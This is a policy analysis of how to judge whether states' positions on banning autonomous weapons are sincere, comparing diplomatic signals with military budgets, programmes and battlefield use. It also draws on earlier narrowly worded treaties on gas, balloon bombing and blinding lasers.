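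An offer to ban a weapon is better evidence that a state would comply if the weapon is close to ready, wanted by the army or already funded. Closeness alone matters least, because a state loses nothing by giving up a weapon its commanders don't want. Doctrine, exercises and requests to industry are all evidence that an army wants a weapon. Funding is the most useful sign, because a budget line or a prototype usually means both that somebody wants the weapon and that engineers think they can build it. If 60 per cent of states that would comply with a ban, but only 30 per cent of those that would defect, would offer to ban a funded weapon, the offer raises the estimated chance of compliance from 40 to 57 per cent.

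Some defectors would still make the offer, because they expect to cheat without being caught or expect another state to block the treaty. A rough formula covers all three considerations:

expected cost to a defector = *p* × *q* × *V*

Here *p* is the probability that the ban takes effect for the state, *q* the probability that others discover a breach and make the state give up the weapon, and *V* the weapon's value to the state. If a swarm is worth 100, *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is 30 per cent, a defector's expected loss from the offer is 3. If *p* rises to 80 per cent and *q* to 90 per cent, the expected loss is 72. For the unstoppable weapon, *V* is about zero, so the expected loss stays near zero whatever the treaty provides.

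The CCW decides by consensus, so the chance that an offer made there becomes binding (*p*) is low as long as Russia is likely to block a binding text. Even an impressive offer in the CCW is therefore weaker evidence of a state's intentions than the same offer in a forum that decides by majority vote.

### Rating the features of a position

The ratings below are judgments about what each feature would cost a government that planned to defect.

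| Feature | Cost to a would-be defector | What lowers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts verification | High | Inspectors can see the hardware but not the software |
| Cancels a programme | High if the weapon works and the army wants it | The programme was already failing, or the engineers and designs remain |
| Bans development as well as use | Medium, or high with verification | Nobody can tell military research from civilian research |
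| Passes a domestic law | Medium | Exemptions, secrecy, easy repeal |
| Accepts a strict exit clause | Low to medium | Short notice, or freedom to build while still a party |
| Makes a voluntary declaration | Low | General wording, no reporting |

Cancelled programmes need the most checking, because armies drop weapons for being late or over budget and a government can then present the decision as restraint. It therefore matters what the army thought of the weapon in the month before the decision. An honest government also loses something by cancelling, as Yoder's argument implies, so a lack of cancellations isn't much evidence of bad faith.

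A state bound only by a ban on use can wait until wartime to decide whether to break it, whereas breaking a ban on development means cheating for years and involving many more people. The chair of the expert group dropped the paragraph on making and stockpiling in September 2026, so a government that asks for it back in 2027 will be offering to accept a restriction that a state planning to cheat would rather avoid.

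A domestic law constrains a government more than a policy does, because changing it takes a legislature and officials who break it may face a court. How much more depends largely on whether the country's courts can rule against its army. The American directive on autonomous weapons is only a policy, which the Defense Department can revise by itself.

A request for an exit clause is hard to interpret because states that intend to comply want one too. A party to a CCW protocol can leave on a year's notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. That second condition would hinder a state that wanted to keep a weapon in reserve for war, so an attempt to remove it from a protocol on AI weapons would be a more worrying sign than a request for the usual right to leave.

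### The American declaration of 2023

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, on the last day of the first REAIM summit, which had its own separate declaration. Washington wanted to define irresponsible conduct "in far more granular detail", according to Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The US declaration requires military AI to comply with international law and places its use within a responsible human chain of command.

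The declaration gained endorsers quickly. Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) counted 47 endorsing states in November 2023. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 by the first plenary meeting in March 2024, where the states planned three working groups. Endorsing states promise to apply ten measures when they develop or use military AI. Under one measure, reprinted by Inside Unmanned Systems, states "should pursue continued discussions" and establish other practices that the endorsers "find appropriate".

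By the ratings above, this signal requires little of a state. An endorsing state gives up no named weapon, admits no inspectors and can leave without any legal procedure. Endorsement required even less of the United States, because its forces already had a directive requiring senior review of some autonomous weapons. The meetings and working groups took staff time, but a government that planned to ignore the measures could have spared that too.

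Refusing the declaration was also weak evidence of a state's intentions, although refusing a statement that commits a state to little is usually informative. Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia were missing from the list, according to The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*. China and Russia had a reason to stay away unrelated to their weapons, since the text was an American project. An analyst who applied the 25 per cent from the table to China and Russia would confuse dislike of the sponsor with dislike of the limits.

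American policy has since moved away from the declaration. An AI strategy of 9 January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and allows "any lawful use", as Just Security reported. Hiebert quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promising "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in September 2025. In February 2026 the United States sent a much smaller delegation to the REAIM summit than it had in 2024, according to CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, and did not sign the summit's text. It is unclear whether the administration still considers the 2023 endorsement current. The strategy does not plainly breach the declaration, which also asks for lawful use, but the declaration's wording is so general that few policies would breach it.

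None of this shows that the Biden administration was insincere in 2023. Standard models assume that a state's preferences stay fixed, but governments and their aims change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this problem a "type shift". An analyst in 2023 might have given Biden's officials a 90 per cent chance of honouring the declaration, and a successor from the other party a 30 per cent chance. With an even chance of a change of party, the forecast for 2026 would have been 60 per cent, even though the declaration was probably sincere.

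Patell and Guest add the case of a "power shift", in which a country might gain overwhelming power from AI and the benefit of breaking a promise could outweigh any penalty now imaginable. The same reasoning applies to a lead in drone swarms, though the benefit would be much smaller. A penalty that deters a state when it is level with its rivals may not deter it once it is ahead.

### Whether broken promises cost leaders anything

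A public commitment ties a leader's hands only if somebody punishes the leader for breaking it, and studies of past crises have found little sign that voters do. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found "hardly any" evidence of domestic audience costs. Leaders avoided threats that would bind them, and voters cared more about the policy than about whether it matched earlier statements. Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 historical study also found little evidence of them. According to the course notes *Audience costs*, he chose great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war.

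Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs may work without being visible. If leaders knew that voters would punish a bluff severely, they would not bluff, and nobody would observe the punishment. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) reports that some researchers therefore call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, add that a leader who made a speech to tie their own hands would be unlikely to record that motive, so the lack of archival evidence proves little. They also doubt that the public knows enough about foreign crises to punish bluffs.

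Survey experiments find audience costs. In one that Trager reviews, the audience cost rose with the specificity of the threat, and in another it was larger when the leader had used force rather than only threatened it. Snyder and Borghard argue from historical evidence that a leader who left a loophole can claim that the case falls outside the promise. The findings on specificity and vagueness both suggest that a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons constrains a government much less than a ban on weapons that pick their own human targets.

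This dispute concerns threats, and the evidence for audience costs is weaker still when governments promise restraint. Yoder reports experiments in which audience costs were smaller for assurances than for threats, or absent. A public that dislikes a rival will rarely punish its own government for breaking a promise to that rival. Allies might, but only if they disapprove of the breach and could manage without the state that committed it. An analyst should therefore count a public promise as hand-tying only if they can name who would punish a breach and how. Trager cites work showing that most kinds of autocracy can also generate audience costs, so the question is worth asking about Beijing and Moscow, where the audience would be officials and generals.

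### What cheap talk can still reveal

Statements that are easy to make can still be informative, even between adversaries. Trager found that about half of the inferences British policymakers recorded between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters. This doesn't show that their conclusions were right, but they would have had strong reasons to stop listening to such talk if it had been useless.

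One explanation is that states protect their reputations. In a model by Anne Sartori that Trager describes, a state caught bluffing loses the ability to persuade others later, so it usually tells the truth. It still bluffs when an issue is worth the risk of being caught but not worth a war. A weapon that a state wants badly but would not fight over is such an issue, so a good record on minor promises is limited reassurance about an important one.

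A statement can also be informative because it harms the speaker somewhat. In Trager's 2010 model, a threat can backfire on the state that makes it, so a state that threatens anyway is probably serious. Openly opposing a ban also loses a state goodwill. When Russia tells a room of mostly pro-treaty states that it wants no new restrictions, an analyst can believe it more readily than if it had declared support. Russia may still be exaggerating, because a state that is bargaining gains by seeming harder to satisfy than it is, and under the consensus rule the others may soften the text to bring it in.

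Admissions of flexibility are even more useful. In another of Trager's models, diplomats convince each other that they are firm on some issues by admitting that they are flexible on others. The admission is believable because it gives away bargaining power. Suppose a government says it will never give up software that lets a drone finish its attack after jamming, but can do without weapons that pick out individual people. Even with no inspection or law behind it, this statement reveals more than a general call for human control, because a government that intended to keep both would not want to give up bargaining power over one of them. A delegate can draw out such an admission by asking which of two weapons the government would rather keep.

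## Comparing the position with weapons programmes and military practice

A delegate can sincerely say that a government does not need a weapon while its defence ministry is paying a company to build one. An analyst can check for this by comparing the weapons a state's position would and would not ban with those its forces are buying, testing and using.

A state may propose a ban that excludes drones their crews can recall while its air force is developing such drones. This is only weak evidence of hedging, because nearly every army wants to be able to recall its drones, and an honest government would also exclude weapons it considers legitimate. The order of events is more informative. If the state first proposed a broad ban and added the exclusion once the drone was under development, it probably narrowed the ban to protect the drone. Occasionally a state develops a weapon that its own proposed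 ban would cover. It will eventually have to give up either the weapon or the position, and the size of the weapon's budget is a fair guide to which it will keep.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

| Evidence | What it can establish | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | What a government will pay for | High in countries with open budgets, but a request is not yet spending, and secret programmes are missing |
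| Contracts and orders | That a weapon is on its way | High for numbers, low for how autonomous the weapon is |
| Tests and competitions | What engineers are attempting | Medium, because organisers publicise successes |
| Doctrine and directives | What commanders may do | Medium, because rules have exemptions and waivers |
| Exports | What the maker offers foreign buyers | Medium, because sales brochures exaggerate |
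| Battlefield use | That the weapon works outside a test range | High with wreckage, low when it rests on one side's word |

The same drone may look more or less autonomous depending on who describes it, because a company gains by selling it as autonomous and a ministry facing criticism gains by calling it supervised. A manufacturer's admission that its drone still needs a pilot therefore deserves more weight than its claim that the drone doesn't need one.

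Missing evidence is harder to interpret. Ukrainian forces reportedly tested drones that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight around the middle of 2024. The test became public only on 10 June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), even though reporters and amateur investigators follow the war daily. The United States publishes its policy on autonomous weapons, but a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The lack of an announced approval therefore does not show that no weapon has passed review.

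A lack of reports about a weapons test is stronger evidence that no test took place when a test would probably have become public. Suppose there is an even chance that a state has tested drones that attack people without a human decision, and that 30 per cent of such tests become public within a year. After a year without any report, the probability falls only from 50 to 41 per cent. If the press and parliament would uncover 80 per cent of such tests, the probability would fall to 17 per cent. Silence about a Chinese or Russian programme should therefore change a forecast very little, because tests there are less likely to become public.

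### China's swarms and its call for a ban

Kania (2018) recounts in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that China supported a binding protocol in December 2016 to "fill the legal gap". China's April 2018 paper left out that support and introduced the five traits. Days later, on 13 April, its delegation called for a protocol but stressed that it would ban only use. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. The competition would also explore new ways of fighting with them.

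The shared date proves little, because diplomats in Geneva and air force officers at home could easily have made their announcements without consulting each other. The announcements were also compatible. A ban on use would let China develop swarms, and a swarm that its operators can recall lacks one of the five traits. Kania concluded only that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop China from building its own autonomous weapons.

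The order of events over several years is better evidence than a coincidence on a single day. In the 1990s China bought the Israeli Harpy, an anti-radar loitering munition, and in 2017 it paraded a similar weapon of its own. Its army was already pursuing swarms when its diplomats drafted the five traits. China therefore narrowed its position after acquiring one weapon that a broader definition would have covered and while working on another.

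Chinese doctrine and equipment have developed in the same direction since. The 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2020 a state-owned electronics company released a video of a truck launching a volley of small attack drones from tubes. At the September 2025 parade in Beijing, the army displayed drones built to fly beside crewed fighters, large uncrewed submarines and ground robots. China chose to publish all of this, and a parade does not show who approves an attack. The evidence is good enough to conclude that China wants large numbers of uncrewed weapons, but not that it has fielded any that choose human targets by themselves.

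Kania argued that the Chinese army values centralised command and is reluctant to give its own officers much freedom, so it would be slow to trust a machine with more. If so, China will probably keep the promise it has offered. The position closely fits the programmes but barely addresses intermediate weapons, such as a swarm that officers could recall but normally leave to choose its own targets.

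### The American directive and its late revision

The United States says existing law and national guidelines are enough, so its own guidelines are effectively part of its position. At the September talks, it also sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that a weapon will stop or request operator input if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended.

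The directive gives the department considerable discretion. Formal development begins only after early research and preliminary design, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. Almost any American weapon could be consistent with such a policy, so consistency is weak evidence of restraint.

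On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and eliminate "unnecessary barriers". It also requires that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the expert group adopted its report in Geneva. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that the government had published no new version by late September. There was still no public sign of one in early December.

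In September, the American and Russian delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" from the Geneva text, three months after Trump had demanded reliable AI from his own agencies in the memorandum. The final report also lost explainability and traceability, although the 2023 directive requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and that can explain its workings to them. The United States probably objected to foreign governments holding it to these standards, not to the standards themselves. If the new directive keeps the requirements for auditing and explanation, this reading holds, but if it drops them, the deletions were early evidence of a change in American policy.

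Congress may settle part of the question first. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would put the directive's reviews into law, Liang reports. It would also require that operators can supervise and stop these systems, that the systems record how they selected targets, and that the department track failures and near misses. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and neither had become law when Liang wrote. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a former marine, asked whether a 90-day rewrite allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. A law would matter to a forecast because a new Pentagon directive could not undo it.

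### American money and organisation

The Pentagon's budget is clearer than its policy. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced an earlier drone programme called Replicator, began in late 2025 with $225 million. For the 2027 fiscal year the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS. That is about 240 times as much, but it is only a request, and much of the money would buy drones that people still fly.

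The same year's request cut the proposed budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, Liang reports. The office judges whether weapons work against an enemy trying to deceive them, and it sets testing standards under the directive. A government that planned to take the reviews seriously would probably give the office more money as the number of autonomous weapons grew. The Pentagon may intend to do more testing within the armed services, but the cut is evidence that it values speed over scrutiny.

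The department's contracts support the same reading. The AI strategy of January 2026 called for suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The dispute shows that officials wanted to keep the option of autonomous use, but not that they had a weapon ready, because they may have cared more about who decides how the models are used. The June memorandum requires that no company be able to block a system on which American forces depend.

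| Date | Programmes and policy at home | Position abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Directive revised | Launches a voluntary declaration on military AI |
| Late 2025 | Autonomous Warfare Group starts work | Opposes a UN text on military AI that it had backed in 2024 |
| January–February 2026 | "Any lawful use" order; war with Iran begins | Declines to sign the summit text in Spain |
| June 2026 | Order to revise the directive | Takes part in the talks on the chair's draft |
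| September 2026 | Deadline for the directive passes; Hegseth announces an Autonomous Warfare Command | Helps to remove safeguards from the Geneva report |
| October–November 2026 | Memo sets a timetable for the command | Votes against the UN draft; proposes a non-binding document |

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. Planning a headquarters led by a four-star officer suggests that the Pentagon expects to keep buying autonomous weapons for years.

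A senior diplomat quoted by the Reuters reporter Le Poidevin in September said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The new money, the contract order and the war had all come first. This doesn't prove that the programme caused the change, because the new administration opposes many UN texts anyway. American opposition to binding rules is also older than the spending, but in 2026 the United States went further than before to weaken even a non-binding document.

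### AI targeting in the Iran war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Anthropic's model Claude provided a reasoning layer in Maven, and Anduril's Lattice software combined sensor data. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the operation, credited AI with cutting work from hours or days to seconds.

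Maven recommended targets and people reviewed them. Its use in the war therefore contradicted neither the directive nor the CCW's description of an autonomous weapon, both of which depend on whether a person selects the target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams worked at once and planners had surely prepared some targets before the war. An analyst needs to know how many minutes reviewers spent on each recommendation and what share they rejected.

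The worst known failure came on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, and that reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether a person checked the target and missed the error or barely looked at it.

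Two experts whom O'Connor interviewed disagree about the main danger. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment worries that people have very little time to review each target, which makes meaningful control harder. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, thinks that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Lewis's test is easier for an outsider to apply, because outsiders can see whether a government publishes its investigations. The United States has not published one on Minab.

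Israel has used the targeting systems Gospel and Lavender for years. Like the United States, it argues that existing law is enough, and its use of these systems can fit that position as long as a person formally approves each target.

CSIS proposes to close this gap by treating software as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and direct force without further human intervention. The directive's definition would allow this reading, but officials still apply it mainly to drones and munitions. If the revised directive covers targeting software, it will strengthen the American claim that national rules are enough. Otherwise, the systems that most influenced the choice of targets in Iran will stay outside the senior reviews.

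### Russia's position and its AI-guided drones

Russia insists that each state choose its own form of human control, which leaves it free to field nearly anything the law of armed conflict permits. Its practice is consistent with this position. CSIS describes the V2U as a fully autonomous drone that Russia keeps improving in Ukraine.

The same paper states both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both can be true if they use different standards. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone given only a goal plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds its target and chooses how to strike. The test in the American directive is only whether a weapon can select and engage targets, which a much simpler drone can do. Analysts who quote the phrase "fully autonomous" from a report should include the report's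 definition.

The best-documented case is a strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) relays the New York Times' account that Russian operators programmed a small drone with experimental AI to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with an ordinary Nvidia chip.

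Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who supports a treaty, argues that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. Russia could reply that they selected particular tanks at a particular station. The drone would then resemble a fire-and-forget missile and could fall under the exclusion in paragraph 25 of the Geneva report. The forensic finding that no link existed does not settle who is right, because a guided missile may have no link either. Only the mission software would show whether the drone was searching for one set of tanks or for anything that resembled them. The deaths may also have resulted from poor navigation rather than a poor choice of target. Whether the tanks were a lawful target is a separate question.

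Russia probably adopted its position to keep the freedom to build such drones. It did not adopt it to excuse this one, because it was already voting against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, well before the strike. Its language has since softened a little, and only two months after the strike its delegate was calling human control important. An analyst who followed only the speeches would have concluded that Russia was moving towards the majority, but its drones were flying with less human control than before.

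### Ukraine's rule and its reported test

In Ukraine, practice appears to have conflicted with a rule. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, and its military says it follows the law of armed conflict. Yet in the test reported from 2024, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and killed two Russian soldiers.

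The main public source for the test is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules and sells the technology that would benefit, so there is reason to discount claims about how well the drones worked. But a company seeking orders from a government has less reason to invent a test that might embarrass that government. The test probably took place, though independent evidence is lacking.

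The test may not have broken the rule, which may have come into force later or allowed an exception for experiments. If the rule was already in force, Ukraine suspended it for a trial and then returned to it, which is a different kind of defection from abandoning it. Since then the rule appears to have held in at least one project. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous drones to intercept other aircraft, and a person must still act at the last step.

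### What a programme cannot reveal

A weapon's capability does not show how an army intends to use it. An army may give a drone the ability to choose its own targets only for when jamming cuts the control link, or only to match a rival, and never use it against people. It may also intend to use it against people routinely. The Ukrainian drones in the 2024 test had a setting that their makers called "Terminator mode", so the same drone could be piloted on one flight and act as an autonomous weapon on the next.

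The American directive counts a weapon with both supervised and autonomous modes as autonomous, even if crews mostly use the supervised one. It also requires new approval when an update to a weapon's algorithms takes it substantially outside what officials approved before. Foreign analysts lack inside access and see the same airframe before and after the update. They can tell from budgets and factories, years in advance, that a state is acquiring drones, but the change from supervised to autonomous use could take an afternoon.

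Staffing is harder to change quickly and easier to observe. CSIS estimates that a typical strike by one first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. A unit of 64 drones crewed the same way would need 192 to 384 people. If an army plans to operate such a unit with a dozen, software must be doing most of the crews' work, and one person will have to approve attacks by many drones at once. Unit sizes, training courses and job descriptions are therefore worth tracking alongside the weapons. The November memo on the American command set 4 December 2026 as the deadline for the armed services to receive instructions on new career fields for robotics. The number of operators the services plan for each drone will be better evidence of how much human control the Pentagon expects than the word it uses to describe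 the drone.

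## Earlier treaties with narrow definitions and what states did next

Budgets and staffing plans show what an army wants now, but because no treaty on AI weapons exists, only older treaties can show what governments do once a narrow definition becomes law. Governments wrote such definitions for poison gas in 1899 and for blinding lasers in 1995, and China and Russia proposed one for weapons in space in 2008. A ban on bombing from balloons, also from 1899, was broadly worded but lasted only five years.

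### Gas shells and chlorine cylinders

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). Because the ban covered only projectiles, and only those with that sole purpose, it did not apply to gas spread by other means or to shells that also threw splinters. Every army with modern artillery had an interest in the second limit, because high-explosive shells give off poisonous fumes and a broader text might have covered them. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, rejected even the narrow text, arguing that nobody had yet made such shells and that gas was no crueller than other weapons.

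The Hague regulations on land warfare, from the same conference, had a broader rule that banned poison and poisoned weapons outright. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, the gas declaration only applied the older custom against poison to one kind of weapon.

Germany fired irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 and at Bolimów in January 1915. According to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, both attacks failed, as did the tear-gas grenades that French troops had used since August 1914. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres released about 150 tonnes of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front. The cloud reportedly injured about 5,000 people and killed about 1,000.

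Germany used cylinders because the army needed to save ammunition, according to the history by Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017) in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare*. Fritz Haber, the chemist behind the attack, would have preferred shells. He later testified that the chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, had apparently reviewed the legal question himself and was sure that gas was permissible. No surviving document records the motive. The declaration mentioned only projectiles, a gap that probably had little influence on the choice of cylinders but was useful for Germany's legal defence.

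Germany at first defended its use of gas mainly with arguments other than the loophole. *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas*, an official press report of 25 June 1915, argued that France had started gas warfare, and printed a French ministry note on grenades whose vapours were "not deadly, at least when small quantities are used". The Cologne Gazette, in a semi-official article summarised in the Evening Post's *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915), argued that the Hague rules were meant to stop gas shells from falling on soldiers who had no chance to escape, and that a drifting cloud was more like flooding a trench. The literal argument also came up in London, where, according to Hansard (1915), a British minister conceded in May that the declaration's terms forbade only projectiles, but added that its object was obviously the diffusion of gas "rather than the means by which they were diffused".

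After the war, German lawyers took the argument from the wording further. Some claimed that gas was not a "poison", and others that German gas shells fell outside the declaration because spreading gas was not their only purpose. They needed the second argument because the army had gone back to shells during the war, after wind made gas clouds unreliable. German gunners learned to fire an irritant that forced men to tear off their masks, followed by phosgene or mustard gas. Germany was then doing what the Cologne Gazette had described as forbidden.

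Britain and France did not hold to the ban either. They set up their own gas programmes within weeks of Ypres and later called their use of gas a reprisal. The legal historian Miloš Vec, writing in the volume by Friedrich and colleagues, found surprisingly little official protest on legal grounds, and the first formal appeal to all the warring powers came from the ICRC in February 1918. A better-drafted declaration would have deprived Germany of an excuse but would hardly have prevented the attack, since the narrow one did not stop either side from firing gas shells.

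Governments then adopted broader wording. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". Later treaties rest on the General Purpose Criterion, which The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons, traces to disarmament talks in the 1930s. The criterion bans any toxic chemical unless it is for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, so changing the gas or its container does not avoid the ban. Iraq was bound by the 1925 protocol but still used gas against Iran in the 1980s and against the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. Neither Iran nor the Kurds could retaliate on the same scale.

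### The balloon ban that nobody had to break

Russia proposed the ban on dropping explosives from balloons when it drew up the programme for the 1899 conference. Delegates accepted the ban for five years, and it also covered other new methods of a similar kind. Balloons had played only a small part in war by then. France was among the states that ratified the ban, which expired on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*.

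By the second Hague conference, in 1907, airships and aeroplanes had improved, and the great powers had become more cautious. The new declaration, reprinted by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1910), was to run "for a period extending to the close of the Third Peace Conference". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* show which states joined.

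| Great power | The 1907 declaration |
|---|---|
| Britain, United States | Signed, and ratified in November 1909 |
| Austria-Hungary | Signed but never ratified |
| France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia | Stayed out |

In 1898 Russia proposed the ban on dropping bombs from balloons, but in 1907 it declined to renew it. Its diplomats may have been sincere the first time, because Russia was then giving up almost nothing. Britain stayed out in 1899 but joined in 1907, when it had reason to fear that airships would make the sea a poorer defence.

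Both declarations bound states only in wars between parties, and ceased to apply once a non-party joined the fighting. The 1907 declaration therefore did not apply when war broke out in 1914, because France, Germany and Russia had not joined it, and German forces were soon bombing civilian targets from the air. Ethiopia joined on 2 August 1935, two months before Italy invaded, but this did not help because Italy had never joined. The third conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force.

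The time limit in the 1899 declaration allowed every power to change its position without breaking a commitment. A badly drafted review clause can have the same effect, so an analyst should check what happens to a ban if the parties do nothing. Under some clauses the ban continues until the parties agree to change it, while the 1899 ban expired at the end of its term.

The 1907 conference left one permanent rule on bombing from the air. Delegates who had failed to ban the practice added the words "by whatever means" to the ban on attacking undefended towns, so that it covered aircraft. The rule restricted states less than a full ban would have, since they could still bomb defended towns.

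### How the laser protocol became narrow

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", whether this is their only combat function or one of several. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye, or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. The protocol also bans states from transferring these weapons to anyone, but not from developing, making or storing them.

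Sweden had started the campaign nine years earlier. When it and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought blinding lasers were science fiction. Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later talks, describes them in detail in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Sweden's proposal would have banned using any laser beam against people when serious eye damage was intended or expected.

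Britain, France and the United States narrowed the protocol on blinding laser weapons. Britain feared that soldiers using laser range-finders, which measure the distance to a target, would face war crimes charges if they accidentally blinded someone. France wanted to keep lasers that detect enemy optics. The United States still opposed any protocol in January 1995, when its delegate Michael Matheson said that the harm to legitimate uses of lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

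Washington reversed its position on 1 September 1995, after a Human Rights Watch report and a letter from 51 members of Congress. The Pentagon's new policy prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision", and the negotiators took over most of that phrase. The United States had used a broader definition for Soviet weapons, before a rule would cover its own. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) pointed out that ten years earlier, the defence secretary Caspar Weinberger had condemned possible Soviet lasers that could blind soldiers, without excepting soldiers looking through binoculars.

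The negotiators did settle one ambiguity, the meaning of "specifically". The Americans said it covered a weapon for which blinding was only one function, the French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC asked the delegates to write the American reading into the text, and they did so after consulting their capitals. A maker therefore cannot escape the ban by giving a blinding laser a second function, a loophole left by the 1899 phrase "sole object".

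The protocol also does not ban production. Ten states wanted a ban, but four objected that it would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. An Austrian proposal for consultations on compliance was also dropped for lack of time. Article 3 exempts blindness caused incidentally by legitimate military lasers, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". A laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person using them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argued that such blindness is deliberate and that Article 3 does not excuse it, but a government wanting to keep an anti-optics laser could argue that it is incidental.

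### The lasers that existed, and the record since

Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American tactical laser programmes in May 1995, among them Stingray, Dazer and Cobra. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which was mounted on an M16 rifle. The Army said the LCMS could burn a retina from 3,000 feet, but described it as a device for use against optics. On 31 August 1995 the Army ordered 50 prototypes, the first part of a $275 million plan for about 2,500.

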